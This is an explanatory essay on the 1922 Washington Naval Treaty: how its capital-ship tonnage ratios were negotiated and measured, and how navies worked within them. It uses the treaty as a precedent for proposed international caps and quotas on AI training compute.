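# The Washington Naval Treaty's capital-ship ratios as a precedent for capping AI compute

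## What did the 1922 treaty limit, and what would a cap on AI compute limit?

In the Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battle fleets. The treaty was in force from August 1923 until the end of 1936. It capped the total tonnage of each power's capital ships, which in practice meant battleships and battlecruisers. The caps for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty also set a maximum size for any single ship.

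A century later, some researchers and campaigners want states to limit artificial intelligence by a measured quantity too: the computation, or "compute", used to train an AI model. Some have the naval treaty in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the Washington treaty's table of the ships each navy had to scrap.

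### Three navies in 1921

A battleship of 1921 was an armoured ship of roughly 20,000 to 40,000 tons with the heaviest guns afloat. A battlecruiser carried guns of similar size but was faster, usually with thinner armour. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, calls such ships the ultimate symbols of military power in their day and names nuclear weapons as today's equivalent. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, all eight great powers had strong fleets before the First World War, and admirals, politicians and ordinary citizens assumed that a state had to keep adding and modernising battleships to deter or win a war.

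The First World War weakened that belief but didn't end it. The main British and German fleets fought only once, off Jutland, without a decisive result, while German submarines did severe damage to British merchant shipping. After the war, three navies kept ordering battleships even though an American airman, Billy Mitchell, insisted that bombs could sink them.

The American programme of 1916 consisted of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world" and kept the programme going after the armistice. By November 1921 the United States had finished one of the sixteen ships and had spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen.

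Japan responded with the eight-eight plan, which called for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers as powerful as the American ones. Japan's naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of all national spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The Japanese economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who had himself won approval for the ships, now said that the country could not keep up the pace.

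Britain had the largest navy in the world but the least money to replace it. Its economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921. It also owed the United States a large war debt, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George feared that Washington would demand harsh repayment terms if the two countries began a naval arms race. Yet Britain depended on food imported by sea, and its admirals refused to consider having the second-largest navy. *Naval Power* (1921), a press cable printed in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion, projected that Britain would fall to third, with eighteen new American capital ships and sixteen Japanese ones due by 1928.

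So each government was paying for ships mainly because the others were. President Warren Harding opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921, and his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, then made this point to the delegates, saying, "One program inevitably leads to another." His speech, in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), named the ships he wanted each navy to give up. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), an arms-control blog, he offered to scrap 846,000 tons of American ships, finished or under construction, if Britain scrapped 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000. The whole scheme depended on the advice of his naval experts, which he passed on to the conference, that the tonnage of capital ships was a fair measure of the relative strength of navies.

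### What the treaty limited

The table gives the limits in Articles IV to XII of the treaty, from the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). All tonnages are standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

| Class of ship | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy | Largest single ship | Largest gun |
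|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 tons | 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 175,000 tons | 175,000 tons | 35,000 tons | 16 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 tons | 135,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 60,000 tons | 60,000 tons | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 8 inches |
| All other warships | no total | no total | no total | no total | no total | 10,000 tons | 8 inches |

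Some accounts give different totals. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a US Navy history page, lists 500,000 tons for each of the two largest navies and 300,000 for Japan. Those figures come from the plan Hughes proposed on the first day of the conference, as The Spectator (1921) reported it the following week. The negotiators raised them before signing.

Arms controllers distinguish two kinds of limit, and the treaty used both. Quantitative limits cap a state's total, such as 315,000 tons of capital ships, while qualitative limits cap the size or capability of each unit, such as 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns for a single ship. The totals differed by country, but the limits on each new ship were the same for all five powers. Together, the two limits gave the United States and Britain room for fifteen capital ships each at the maximum size, Japan room for nine, and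 France and Italy room for five each.

No fleet matched its total exactly when the treaty was signed. The totals in Article IV are for "replacement tonnage", which is what each navy could own once it had replaced its old ships with new ones. Until then, each navy kept a list of named ships. Britain kept 22 ships totalling 580,450 tons, well over its eventual ceiling. They included the battlecruiser *Hood*, which at 41,200 tons was far too big to build under the new rules. The United States kept 18 ships totalling 500,650 tons, and Japan kept 10 totalling 301,320. The fleets would reach their final totals slowly, because the treaty barred the powers from laying down new capital ships for ten years from November 1921, apart from two British ships and some French and Italian ones. After that, a navy could begin replacing a ship only once seventeen years had passed since its completion.

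The powers limited how far navies could rebuild old ships, since making them as good as new would have been an obvious way around the building pause. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, but with a few exceptions it could not change the side armour or the main guns.

The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of warships up to 10,000 tons with guns up to 8 inches, so a navy could have as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as its government would pay for. Hughes had wanted totals for these ships too, in the same 5:5:3 ratio, but the conference left them out. He had not proposed a limit on naval aircraft because, according to his plan, navies could readily adapt certain types of commercial aircraft, which made a limit impracticable.

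The negotiators expected technology to change. Under Article XXI, the United States had to call a conference eight years after the treaty came into force to consider what changes to the treaty "possible technical and scientific developments" might require. Any power could ask for an earlier conference if it thought a change of circumstances had affected its security.

The main dates are these:

- 12 November 1921: the Washington conference opens.
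- 6 February 1922: the five powers sign the treaty.
- 17 August 1923: the treaty comes into force.
- 1927: a conference at Geneva on smaller warships ends without agreement.
- 22 April 1930: the powers sign the London Naval Treaty.
- 1934: Japan gives formal notice that it will leave the treaty system.
- 1935: Britain and Germany sign a separate naval agreement.
- December 1935: a second naval conference opens in London.
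- 15 January 1936: the Japanese delegates walk out.
- 1936: the United States, Britain and France sign a second London treaty without Japan.
- 31 December 1936: the Washington treaty expires.

### Training compute

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the rules for combining them. To train it, a developer runs text through it as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. A single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Training compute does not include inference compute, which is the computation the finished model uses to answer questions.

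There is a simple rule of thumb for estimating training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train the model on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four.

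The European Commission included worked examples in its July 2025 guidelines, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces two of them. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Six times 3.8 billion times 3.3 trillion is about 7.5 × 10²², the Commission's figure. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training tokens would need a hundred times the compute.

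The other example calculates compute from chip time. A developer trained a model using 370,000 hours of chip time on H100s, Nvidia chips made for AI data centres, and the Commission puts the total at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is roughly 490 trillion operations a second per chip, about half the H100's rated maximum in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. This method matters for enforcement because an outsider may be able to count chips and hours without seeing the model or the training text.

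Even an honest estimate of compute based on hardware can be off by a factor of two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10²² FLOP, which would require each chip to run about twice as fast as in the Commission's example. The two figures may both be right, because chips perform more operations per second when the numbers are less precise, and developers differ in how much of the time they keep their chips busy. Since the proposed limits are usually whole powers of ten, this makes little difference for most models, but it would matter a good deal to a developer who wanted to stay just under a limit.

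A cap on compute must also define what counts, just as the naval powers had to when they left fuel out of a ship's weight. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for a hard limit on training, proposes several counting rules. If a developer trains an existing model further, the new computation is added to the old. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one (distillation), the small model's total includes the training of the large one. Trial runs that people look at and throw away do not count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports disagreement over whether to count only the first, long stage of training or also later refinement and even the running of the model.

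People worry about what a model can do, and the 2025 agreement's drafters say they would rather limit training by the trained system's capabilities than by compute. But a developer cannot test those capabilities until the system exists, and Scholefield and colleagues describe testing for dangerous capabilities as an immature science. A developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, and compute comes from physical chips with a small number of suppliers.

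### Threshold, cap and quota

Writers on AI policy use the word "threshold" for rules of very different strictness, so the terms need fixing.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties, such as reporting or testing, but may still train the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer has additional obligations.

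Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines a compute cap as a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed level of computational resources. Many proposals combine a cap with a lower threshold, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, labels these levels "strict" and "regulated". Four of the eight proposals it compares give a number for the strict level. All four measure training compute in FLOP, but their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference.

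A compute quota limits the total number of AI chips, or the total computing capacity, that a state may hold or buy, regardless of how its developers divide the chips among models.

A quota would limit a state's total computing capacity, while a cap would limit the compute used to train each model. At the speed in the Commission's example, a state with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. Without a cap, it could use nearly all of them to train one model. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, it could train about 150 models at the limit, and a rival with a million of the chips could train about 1,500.

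### Where the two cases match

The 1922 fleet totals resemble national quotas on AI compute. Both limit a physical stock that states can count, and both require someone to decide how much each state gets. The 35,000-ton limit on a ship resembles a cap on a single training run, since each limits the size of any one unit and is the same for everyone.

Some of the treaty's smaller provisions have counterparts too. The rule against rebuilding old battleships resembles a clause in the 2025 draft agreement that sets a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that already exist when the agreement begins. The freedom to build any number of 10,000-ton cruisers is like the freedom to train any number of models below a cap. Article XXI provided for a review after eight years, and proposals for AI include more frequent ones. Scholefield and colleagues cite one plan for states to revisit the limit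 every year and a suggestion that regulators do so every couple of months.

The AI proposals mostly lack the treaty's ratios. The limits that *How to Catch a GPU* tabulates apply to the training of a model or to the speed of computation, which makes them comparable to the treaty's limit on the size of a ship. None sets a total for a named state, which would be the equivalent of the treaty's limit on the size of a fleet.

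The comparison is also inexact in other ways. A battleship lasted twenty years or more and used up part of its owner's allowance. A training run ends within weeks or months, which frees the chips for the next one, and it leaves a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Chips, unlike battleships, also have countless civilian uses. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects the whole approach for this reason, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability and that it is a category error to treat it as a class of weapons for states to count and cap. Hughes's note on aircraft partly supports this view, since the Americans judged in 1921 that they could not limit a military machine with close civilian equivalents, and they did not try. But the objection is stronger against a quota, which would restrict chips for every purpose, than against a cap,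 which would leave most uses unrestricted.

The naval powers also had to consider whether their measure tracked power. Hughes's experts told him that capital-ship tonnage did, though Lloyd George already thought the age of the capital ship was over. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the equivalent claim for AI, calling compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities and citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between training compute and scores on standard tests. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, are much more careful. They treat training compute as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and they warn that better algorithms could sharply reduce the amount an advanced model needs. A cap needs a more reliable measure than a filter does, because it has no second stage in which mistakes about particular models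 can be caught.

A limit also depends on whether the parties accept their shares. Japan's naval planners wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60, in return for concessions over Pacific bases, but by 1936 their successors insisted on equality. States with fewer chips would probably object even to a cap on individual training runs, which sets the same limit for everybody, because the state with the most chips could train the most models up to that limit.

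## How were the ratios set, and why did Japan accept 60 per cent?

Hughes opened the Washington conference with a list of ships to scrap, although the other delegations had expected a speech of welcome. According to The National Interest, he had drawn up the plan with a small group of advisers and kept it secret until he spoke.

Two earlier conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907, had discussed limits on armaments but produced only resolutions in favour of them. Hughes told the delegates that the time for resolutions had passed. Under his plan, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, the United States would scrap fifteen capital ships under construction, which would have totalled 618,000 tons, and fifteen old ones. Britain would give up four new battlecruisers that it had spent money on but not started building, and scrap nineteen older ships. Japan would abandon eight planned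 ships, give up seven newer ones, most of them still under construction, and scrap ten old ones. The Spectator put the total at 66 ships.

Because the plan named ships, each government could work out the same day what it and its rivals would lose. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, Harding had asked for something "sufficiently drastic" to prove he was serious, and the plan was useful to him even if it failed. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept it, but he thought they would be blamed for refusing.

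### Did half-built ships count?

Hughes proposed to freeze the three navies at roughly their relative strength in November 1921. He didn't want to debate how large a navy each country needed, since any government can find reasons for needing more. In a telegram to Tokyo, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that the United States had not selected a ratio for Japan but had "taken the existing naval strength as it stands". By his account, the ratio on that basis was nearer 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, and he had suggested the higher figure for Japan to be generous.

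A rough calculation from the tonnages in Hughes's plan shows that the ratios depended heavily on how one counted ships still under construction. The Americans counted a half-complete ship as half a ship, according to a press cable from Washington now in the National Library of New Zealand.

| What counts | United States | Japan | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships, without *Mutsu* | 728,000 tons | 460,000 tons | 63% |
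| Finished ships, with *Mutsu* | 728,000 tons | 494,000 tons | 68% |
| Finished ships, with *Mutsu*, plus half the tonnage of ships under construction | 1,037,000 tons | 579,000 tons | 56% |

*Mutsu* was a new Japanese battleship that the Americans called unfinished and the Japanese called finished. The last row assumes that every other ship in the yards was half built, which is only a guess. Hughes said that some of the American ships were between 60 and more than 80 per cent complete. If the unfinished ships in both countries were on average 40 per cent complete, Japan would have 58 per cent of the American fleet, and if they were 70 per cent complete, it would have 53 per cent. Japan had close to 70 per cent of the American fleet in finished ships, but under 60 per cent on either assumption once unfinished ships were counted.

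Naval officers from the three countries met to check the American figures. Hughes told the French ambassador that the officers had found no important difference over the numbers themselves but disagreed over whether to count ships under construction, and that the matter had gone back to the heads of the delegations (U.S. State Department, *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand*, 1921).

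Both sides had a reasonable case. An unfinished battleship cannot fight, and the Americans were claiming credit for ships they proposed to destroy. But the United States had already spent heavily on those ships, and without a treaty most of them would have been at sea within a few years, so a count of finished ships alone would soon have been out of date. "Existing strength" gave Hughes a rule that did not depend on anyone's opinion of Japan's needs, but he still had to decide whether unfinished ships counted. He chose to include them, which favoured the United States because it had the most ships under construction.

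### Why 70 per cent?

Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of American strength since 1907, long before Hughes made his offer. Sadao Asada, a historian of the Japanese navy, traces the argument for that ratio in an essay in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). In July 1921 a special navy committee told the navy minister that Japan "absolutely requires" a ratio of 70 per cent or more.

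The dispute looks small in tonnage. Sixty per cent of the final American total of 525,000 tons was 315,000, and 70 per cent would have been 367,500. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the maximum 35,000 tons.

The navy cared about those one and a half ships because it expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific and attack while the Japanese fleet waited near home. Japanese staff officers reasoned that an attacking fleet needed a margin of about 1.5 to 1 to be confident of winning, so Japan needed over two-thirds of the American strength to deny the Americans that margin. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American margin would be 1.43 to 1, which was just too little. If it had 60 per cent, the margin would be 1.67 to 1, which was enough.

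A simple model of battle, Lanchester's square law, makes the difference look larger. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published it during the First World War. Suppose that two fleets have A and B ships still fighting, and that each ship puts enemy ships out of action at the same steady rate, k. Each fleet then shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the other:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

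Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle. A fleet's fighting strength is therefore proportional to the square of the number of its ships. If a fleet of A ships fights a smaller fleet of B ships until the smaller one is destroyed, the larger has √(A² − B²) ships left. The table shows the result for an American fleet of fifteen ships, the number of ships of the maximum size that 525,000 tons allowed.

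| Japan's share | Japanese tonnage | Japanese ships | American margin in numbers | American margin under the square law | American ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 315,000 | 9 | 1.67 to 1 | 2.78 to 1 | 12.0 |
| 66.7% | 350,000 | 10 | 1.50 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 | 11.2 |
| 70% | 367,500 | 10.5 | 1.43 to 1 | 2.04 to 1 | 10.7 |

The model assumes that all the ships are equally good, that all of them fight from the start, and that nobody retreats. It also assumes that every ship can hit any enemy ship, and that gunners switch to a new target as soon as they sink the old one. Real battles didn't work like this. Ships at one end of the line were often out of range of ships at the other, and the fleets at Jutland broke off before either had destroyed the other. If the battle were a series of duels between single ships, each side would lose ships at the same rate, and a fleet of fifteen fighting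 a fleet of nine would have six ships left.

Under either version the Americans win at 70 per cent as well as at 60, so the staff's rule of 1.5 to 1 can't come from gunnery alone. It makes sense only if the attacker loses strength on the way through breakdowns, submarine attacks and ships left behind to guard supplies. Under the square law, Japan would have had to put six American ships out of action before the main battle to fight on even terms at 60 per cent, but only four or five at 70. How many ships the Americans would lose on the way depended on where they could refuel and make repairs, which the Japanese delegation soon took up.

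### The dispute over *Mutsu*

Japan's delegates accepted Hughes's plan in principle within days but asked for changes. In a press statement, they called for slightly more than 60 per cent in general tonnage and near equality in defensive types of ship. At the end of November, a correspondent in Washington reported a rumour that the head of the delegation had formally claimed a ratio of 10:10:7. The report is held in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

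The Japanese also objected to losing *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed her as launched but incomplete. The Japanese replied that she had entered service a few weeks before the conference, so she counted as existing strength under Hughes's own rule. Schoolchildren had also given money towards her, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on battleship history, and the delegation feared that scrapping her would hurt public morale.

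Hughes, the British delegate Arthur Balfour and the Japanese navy minister settled the matter at a long meeting on 13 December, according to a cable in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*. Japan kept *Mutsu* and agreed to scrap an older battleship, *Settsu*, in her place. But *Mutsu* had 16-inch guns, and the other two navies wanted ships to match. The Americans would finish two more battleships with guns of that size, *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, and scrap two old ones. The British had nothing suitable under construction, so they could build two new battleships and would scrap four old ones when these were ready.

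The settlement made the original ceiling of 500,000 tons too low. Replacing two old ships with the two new ones would bring the American fleet to 525,850 tons, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*. The negotiators raised the American and British ceilings to 525,000 tons and the Japanese ceiling from 300,000 to 315,000. The new totals were also convenient because, unlike the old ones, they divided exactly into ships of 35,000 tons.

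Japan may not have come out ahead. Hughes's first plan would have left each of the three navies with one capital ship whose design drew on the lessons of Jutland. The compromise let Japan keep a second, but it also allowed the United States and Britain two more each, for a total of three apiece.

Britain and the United States were also only approximately equal at first. One American officer complained in *Professional Notes* that once both navies had finished their new ships, Britain would have twenty capital ships totalling 558,950 tons and the United States would have eighteen. The difference in tonnage was about equal to one battleship.

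### The places of France and Italy

Hughes had left France and Italy out of his opening plan because of what the war had done to their navies. He told the French ambassador that the United States, Britain and Japan could carry on a building race but France could not, so those three had to agree before anything else was possible. The French worried that the three would settle on a principle that would later count against France.

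The French had reason to worry about ratios based on existing strength, because France had spent four years fighting a land war and had stopped building battleships. In December, the French delegates asked for ten new ships of 35,000 tons each, or 350,000 tons in all, which was more than Japan was getting. Hughes bypassed them and appealed to the prime minister, Aristide Briand, who accepted 175,000 tons on condition that France remained free to build submarines and other smaller ships.

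Italy's position was simpler. According to a December 1921 cable held by the National Library of New Zealand, its delegates wanted a navy as large as France's and a limit as low as possible. Italy got both, since the treaty allowed each country 175,000 tons, a third of the American total. A low limit on a richer neighbour was worth more to Italy than permission to build ships it could not afford, and Japan's navy minister reasoned similarly about the United States.

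### What Japan got in exchange

Japan accepted 60 per cent in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific. Under Article XIX of the treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new ones there, enlarge the repair yards or strengthen the coastal defences, though they could replace worn-out weapons. For the United States, the freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands, but not Hawaii. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong, but not Singapore, Australia or New Zealand. For Japan, it covered Formosa (now Taiwan) and several chains of smaller islands, but not the home islands.

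This was worth so much to Japan because of the geography of the Pacific. The sea route from Hawaii to Manila is nearly 5,000 nautical miles, and neither Guam nor the Philippines had a base that could support a battle fleet. Asada writes in Goldstein and Maurer that Japanese planners expected the Americans to come by way of the Gilbert Islands and Guam. On that route they would also have to deal with the Marshall and Caroline Islands, which Japan had taken from Germany in the war. A damaged American battleship would have to return to Hawaii, while a damaged Japanese ship would be close to its own yards.

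The Japanese staff's own rule gives a rough figure for the exchange. Fifteen American ships against nine Japanese ones is a margin of 1.67 to 1. If the long crossing kept a tenth of the American fleet out of the battle, the margin would fall to 13.5 against 9, which is exactly 1.5 to 1. If it kept out a seventh, or about two ships, the margin would fall to 1.43 to 1, the same as if Japan had 70 per cent and the whole American fleet arrived. A delegate who expected the lack of bases to keep two or more American battleships out of the battle could therefore accept 60 per cent without giving up anything in the western Pacific.

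Hughes didn't think he was giving up much either. According to an article in The National Interest, he correctly believed that Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. The article also concludes that the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Some retired American naval officers called the treaty "the eclipse of American sea power" at the time, protesting that Article XIX had crippled the navy's ability to protect the Philippines.

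Japan's government treated the ratio as one part of a wider settlement. In December, Charles Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, described to Hughes what the foreign minister, Uchida Kōsai, had told the Privy Council, which advised the emperor (*The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*). Uchida had said that Britain, the United States and France would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. A looser pact among four powers was about to replace Japan's alliance with Britain. Uchida also said that the government had taken the ratio question away from the naval experts and that the delegates would settle it on broader grounds than percentages. The councillors understood that Japan would not insist on 70 per cent, and they did not discuss the point.

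### The decoded telegrams

Hughes had another advantage in the bargaining, because American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams. Herbert Yardley, who ran the codebreaking office, told the story in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). In the most useful message, dated 28 November 1921, Tokyo gave its delegates their fallback positions. If they could not get 10 to 7, they should try for 10 to 6.5. If that failed, they could accept 10 to 6, provided the powers guaranteed not to strengthen their Pacific defences.

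Yardley presented this as a decisive advantage, like seeing another player's hidden card at poker. The U.S. Naval Institute history also says the codebreakers helped the Americans, but gives them a smaller role. It says the decoded cables "confirmed the accuracy of press reports" from Tokyo about what Japan would need in order to accept 10:10:6.

The smaller claim fits the order of events better. Hughes proposed 60 per cent on 12 November and told Warren soon afterwards that the government regarded it as essential. Tokyo did not send its fallback positions until 28 November, so the codebreakers can't have given him the number, though they could tell him that it was safe to wait. Warren's reports from Tokyo, based on ordinary conversations with the foreign minister, soon suggested the same. At most, the decoded telegram could have kept Hughes from compromising at 65 per cent. At the final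 totals, those five percentage points come to 26,250 tons, or three-quarters of a battleship.

### The two Katōs

The two men who argued hardest over the ratio were Japanese admirals with the same family name, though they were not related. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, led the delegation, and Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji was its chief naval expert.

Tomosaburō had begun to doubt his own eight-eight plan well before the conference. In February 1919 he told a committee of the Japanese parliament that Japan was not up to a competition with the United States. He argued for the treaty on the same grounds, telling colleagues that because Japan was so much weaker than Britain and America, it would be "to our advantage to keep them tied down" to 10:10:6, in the translation that Costlow quotes. The ratio limited the United States to five ships for every three Japanese ones. Naval Gazing puts the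 Japanese economy at only 18 per cent of the American one. In an open race in which each country spent the same share of its income, Japan could have expected much less than 60 per cent.

He also had a broader idea of security than most of his officers. Asada reports that he thought avoiding war with America through diplomacy was the essence of national defence, and that he cared more about the bases in Guam and the Philippines than about a few points on the ratio. Before giving way, he consulted the navy's leaders in Tokyo, who answered that 70 per cent was mandatory but that a successful conference was also imperative. If the talks collapsed, the naval race would intensify, and Japan could not match the American numbers. They accepted that the figure would have to fall.

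Kanji drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth. He thought the United States could manage with a small peacetime navy because its industry could build ships quickly once a war began. Japan could not do the same, so it needed a large fleet from the first day. He also thought Japan had to win a decisive battle early, because a long war would become a contest of economies. On this view, even equal peacetime tonnage would have favoured the United States, because the treaty capped its fleet but not its shipyards and steel mills.

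He also argued from national honour. He believed a sovereign state had a right to a navy as large as anyone's, so 70 per cent was already the most Japan could concede. He accused the Americans of dictating an unequal treaty, a phrase that carried weight in Japan because Western powers had imposed such treaties on it in the previous century. Only parity would fully meet this objection, and any power in second place can raise it, as China could over AI.

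Kanji's military argument gave Japan a good reason to want 70 per cent, but not to prefer no treaty to one at 60. If the conference had failed, Japan would still have faced the same American shipbuilding industry, and probably a larger American fleet as well.

The weakness in Tomosaburō's case was that Congress might have stopped the American naval programme anyway. A limit on a richer rival is valuable only if the rival would otherwise build. American politicians were already turning against the programme, and Harding had called the conference partly under pressure from Congress. If Congress had refused to pay for the fifteen unfinished ships, Japan might have kept a better ratio without signing anything. But nobody in Tokyo could count on that, because several of the ships were more than half finished and Harding was saying privately that he would race if the talks failed. Japan would also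 have had to find the money for its own programme during a recession. Given what the minister could know in December 1921, accepting the ratio was the better choice.

Tomosaburō won the argument by overruling his subordinate, Kanji, and dismissed the talk of Anglo-American coercion as a fantasy. Without telling him, Kanji ordered a telegraph officer to send his own objections straight to the Naval General Staff, which drew up the navy's war plans. Tomosaburō had expected something like this and had already used a private channel to the vice-minister in Tokyo to secure the approval of the government and of Admiral Tōgō Heihachirō, the navy's most revered officer.

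On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kanji wept and shouted that for him war with America had begun and that Japan would have its revenge. Tomosaburō had thought of putting civilians in charge of the navy ministry and placing the General Staff firmly under the ministry, but he was already ill with cancer and died in August 1923, before he could do either. The officers who later turned the navy against the ratio were mostly Kanji's followers.

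## How was a ship's tonnage measured, and how far did navies cheat?

The ratio fixed each navy's share of tonnage, but it meant little unless the five powers measured tonnage the same way and reported it truthfully.

Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, recounts that before the conference Hughes asked for a "yardstick" by which to limit navies. The request went to the General Board, the US Navy's committee of senior advisers, which treated capital ships as the ultimate measure of naval power. The negotiators then limited those ships by weight. This was sensible because a battleship took about three years to build, on a slipway that was hard to hide, and a heavier ship could carry bigger guns, thicker armour and stronger engines, and cost more. Weight is also a single physical quantity, so governments could use it to compare ships of very different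 design.

An outsider could even estimate it. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, which is why sailors call a ship's weight its displacement. With dimensions in feet, the sum is:

displacement in tons ≈ length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

Beam is the ship's width, and draught is the depth of the hull below the waterline. The block coefficient is the fraction of a box with the ship's length, beam and draught that is filled by the underwater hull, about half for a cruiser. The formula divides by 35 because 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton of 2,240 pounds, the ton used in the treaty.

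In 1929, during talks on cruisers, the Americans proposed an "equivalent tonnage" that allowed for a ship's age and guns as well as its weight. Admiral Hilary Jones, the navy's authority on arms limitation, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. He put a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life at 60 per cent of its original value, while the General Board put it at 50 per cent. A 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would therefore count as 5,760 equivalent tons at the end of its life using Jones's figures, but 4,800 using the Board's figure for age. According to Braisted, the Americans hid the values in their formulas from the British, and the Board still thought plain tonnage in each class of ship was the most dependable measure because the other factors were subjective.

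### Why fuel did not count

A warship's weight changes by thousands of tons as it takes on fuel and stores, so the powers had to agree on what load to include when measuring it. They settled on standard displacement, which leaves out fuel and reserve boiler water. Foreign Relations of the United States prints the full definition, which includes everything else the ship would carry in war, such as its crew, ammunition, food and drinking water.

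No ship ever went to sea in that condition. The obvious alternative was to measure ships with a fixed fraction of their fuel and supplies on board, but according to Naval Gazing, the American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean.

The first American cruisers built to the treaty's limits, the *Pensacola* class, show how much it mattered that fuel was excluded. They weighed about 9,100 tons in standard condition and 11,500 fully loaded, and most of the difference was fuel. If fuel had counted towards the 10,000-ton limit, their designers would have had to remove guns, armour or machinery. Carrying more fuel was still a disadvantage, since larger fuel tanks need a larger hull, and the hull did count.

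The new definition applied only to new ships. Ships already finished kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, and the British used "legend" tons, a measure that gave lower figures. A newspaper report of December 1921, *Smaller Navies*, said that 35,000 legend tons equaled 37,000 tons by American calculation. At a naval conference in Geneva in 1927, the British disclosed that their capital ships totaled about 604,000 standard tons, at least 23,000 more than any total for them in the treaty. Braisted says this made the real ratio closer to 6:5:3 than to 5:5:3. American admirals were shocked, although the British had broken no rule.

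### Designing up to the limit

The simplest way to get more out of a limit was to design a better ship. Before the conference, Britain had planned battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons. The two battleships it was allowed to build instead, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, were limited to 35,000. The designers put all three main gun turrets close together in front of the bridge, so the thickest armour had to cover only a short stretch of the hull. They also accepted a top speed of 23 knots, which saved weight on engines. They were so careful about weight that the ships came out at about 33,300 and 33,700 tons, well under the limit.

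Seventeen years later, American designers worked to the same 35,000-ton limit and maximum gun calibre. The table compares *Nelson* with *South Dakota*, the first ship of her class.

| | *Nelson* | *South Dakota* |
|---|---|---|
| Laid down | 1922 | 1939 |
| Top speed | 23 knots | 27.5 knots |
| Engine power | 45,000 horsepower | 130,000 horsepower |
| Main guns | nine 16-inch | nine 16-inch |
| Weight of one armour-piercing shell | 2,048 pounds | 2,700 pounds |
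| Thickest side armour | 14 inches | 12.2 inches |
| Deck armour over the engines | 3.75 inches | about 6 inches |

*South Dakota* had nearly three times *Nelson*'s engine power, mainly because her boilers made hotter steam at much higher pressure. Both ships had nine guns of the same calibre, but *South Dakota*'s salvo weighed about 24,300 pounds and *Nelson*'s about 18,400. The limit on guns applied to barrel width, so designers could make the shell heavier. *South Dakota*'s side armour was thinner, though it too was sloped to deflect shells. The thicker deck gave better protection against bombs and against shells falling steeply from long range.

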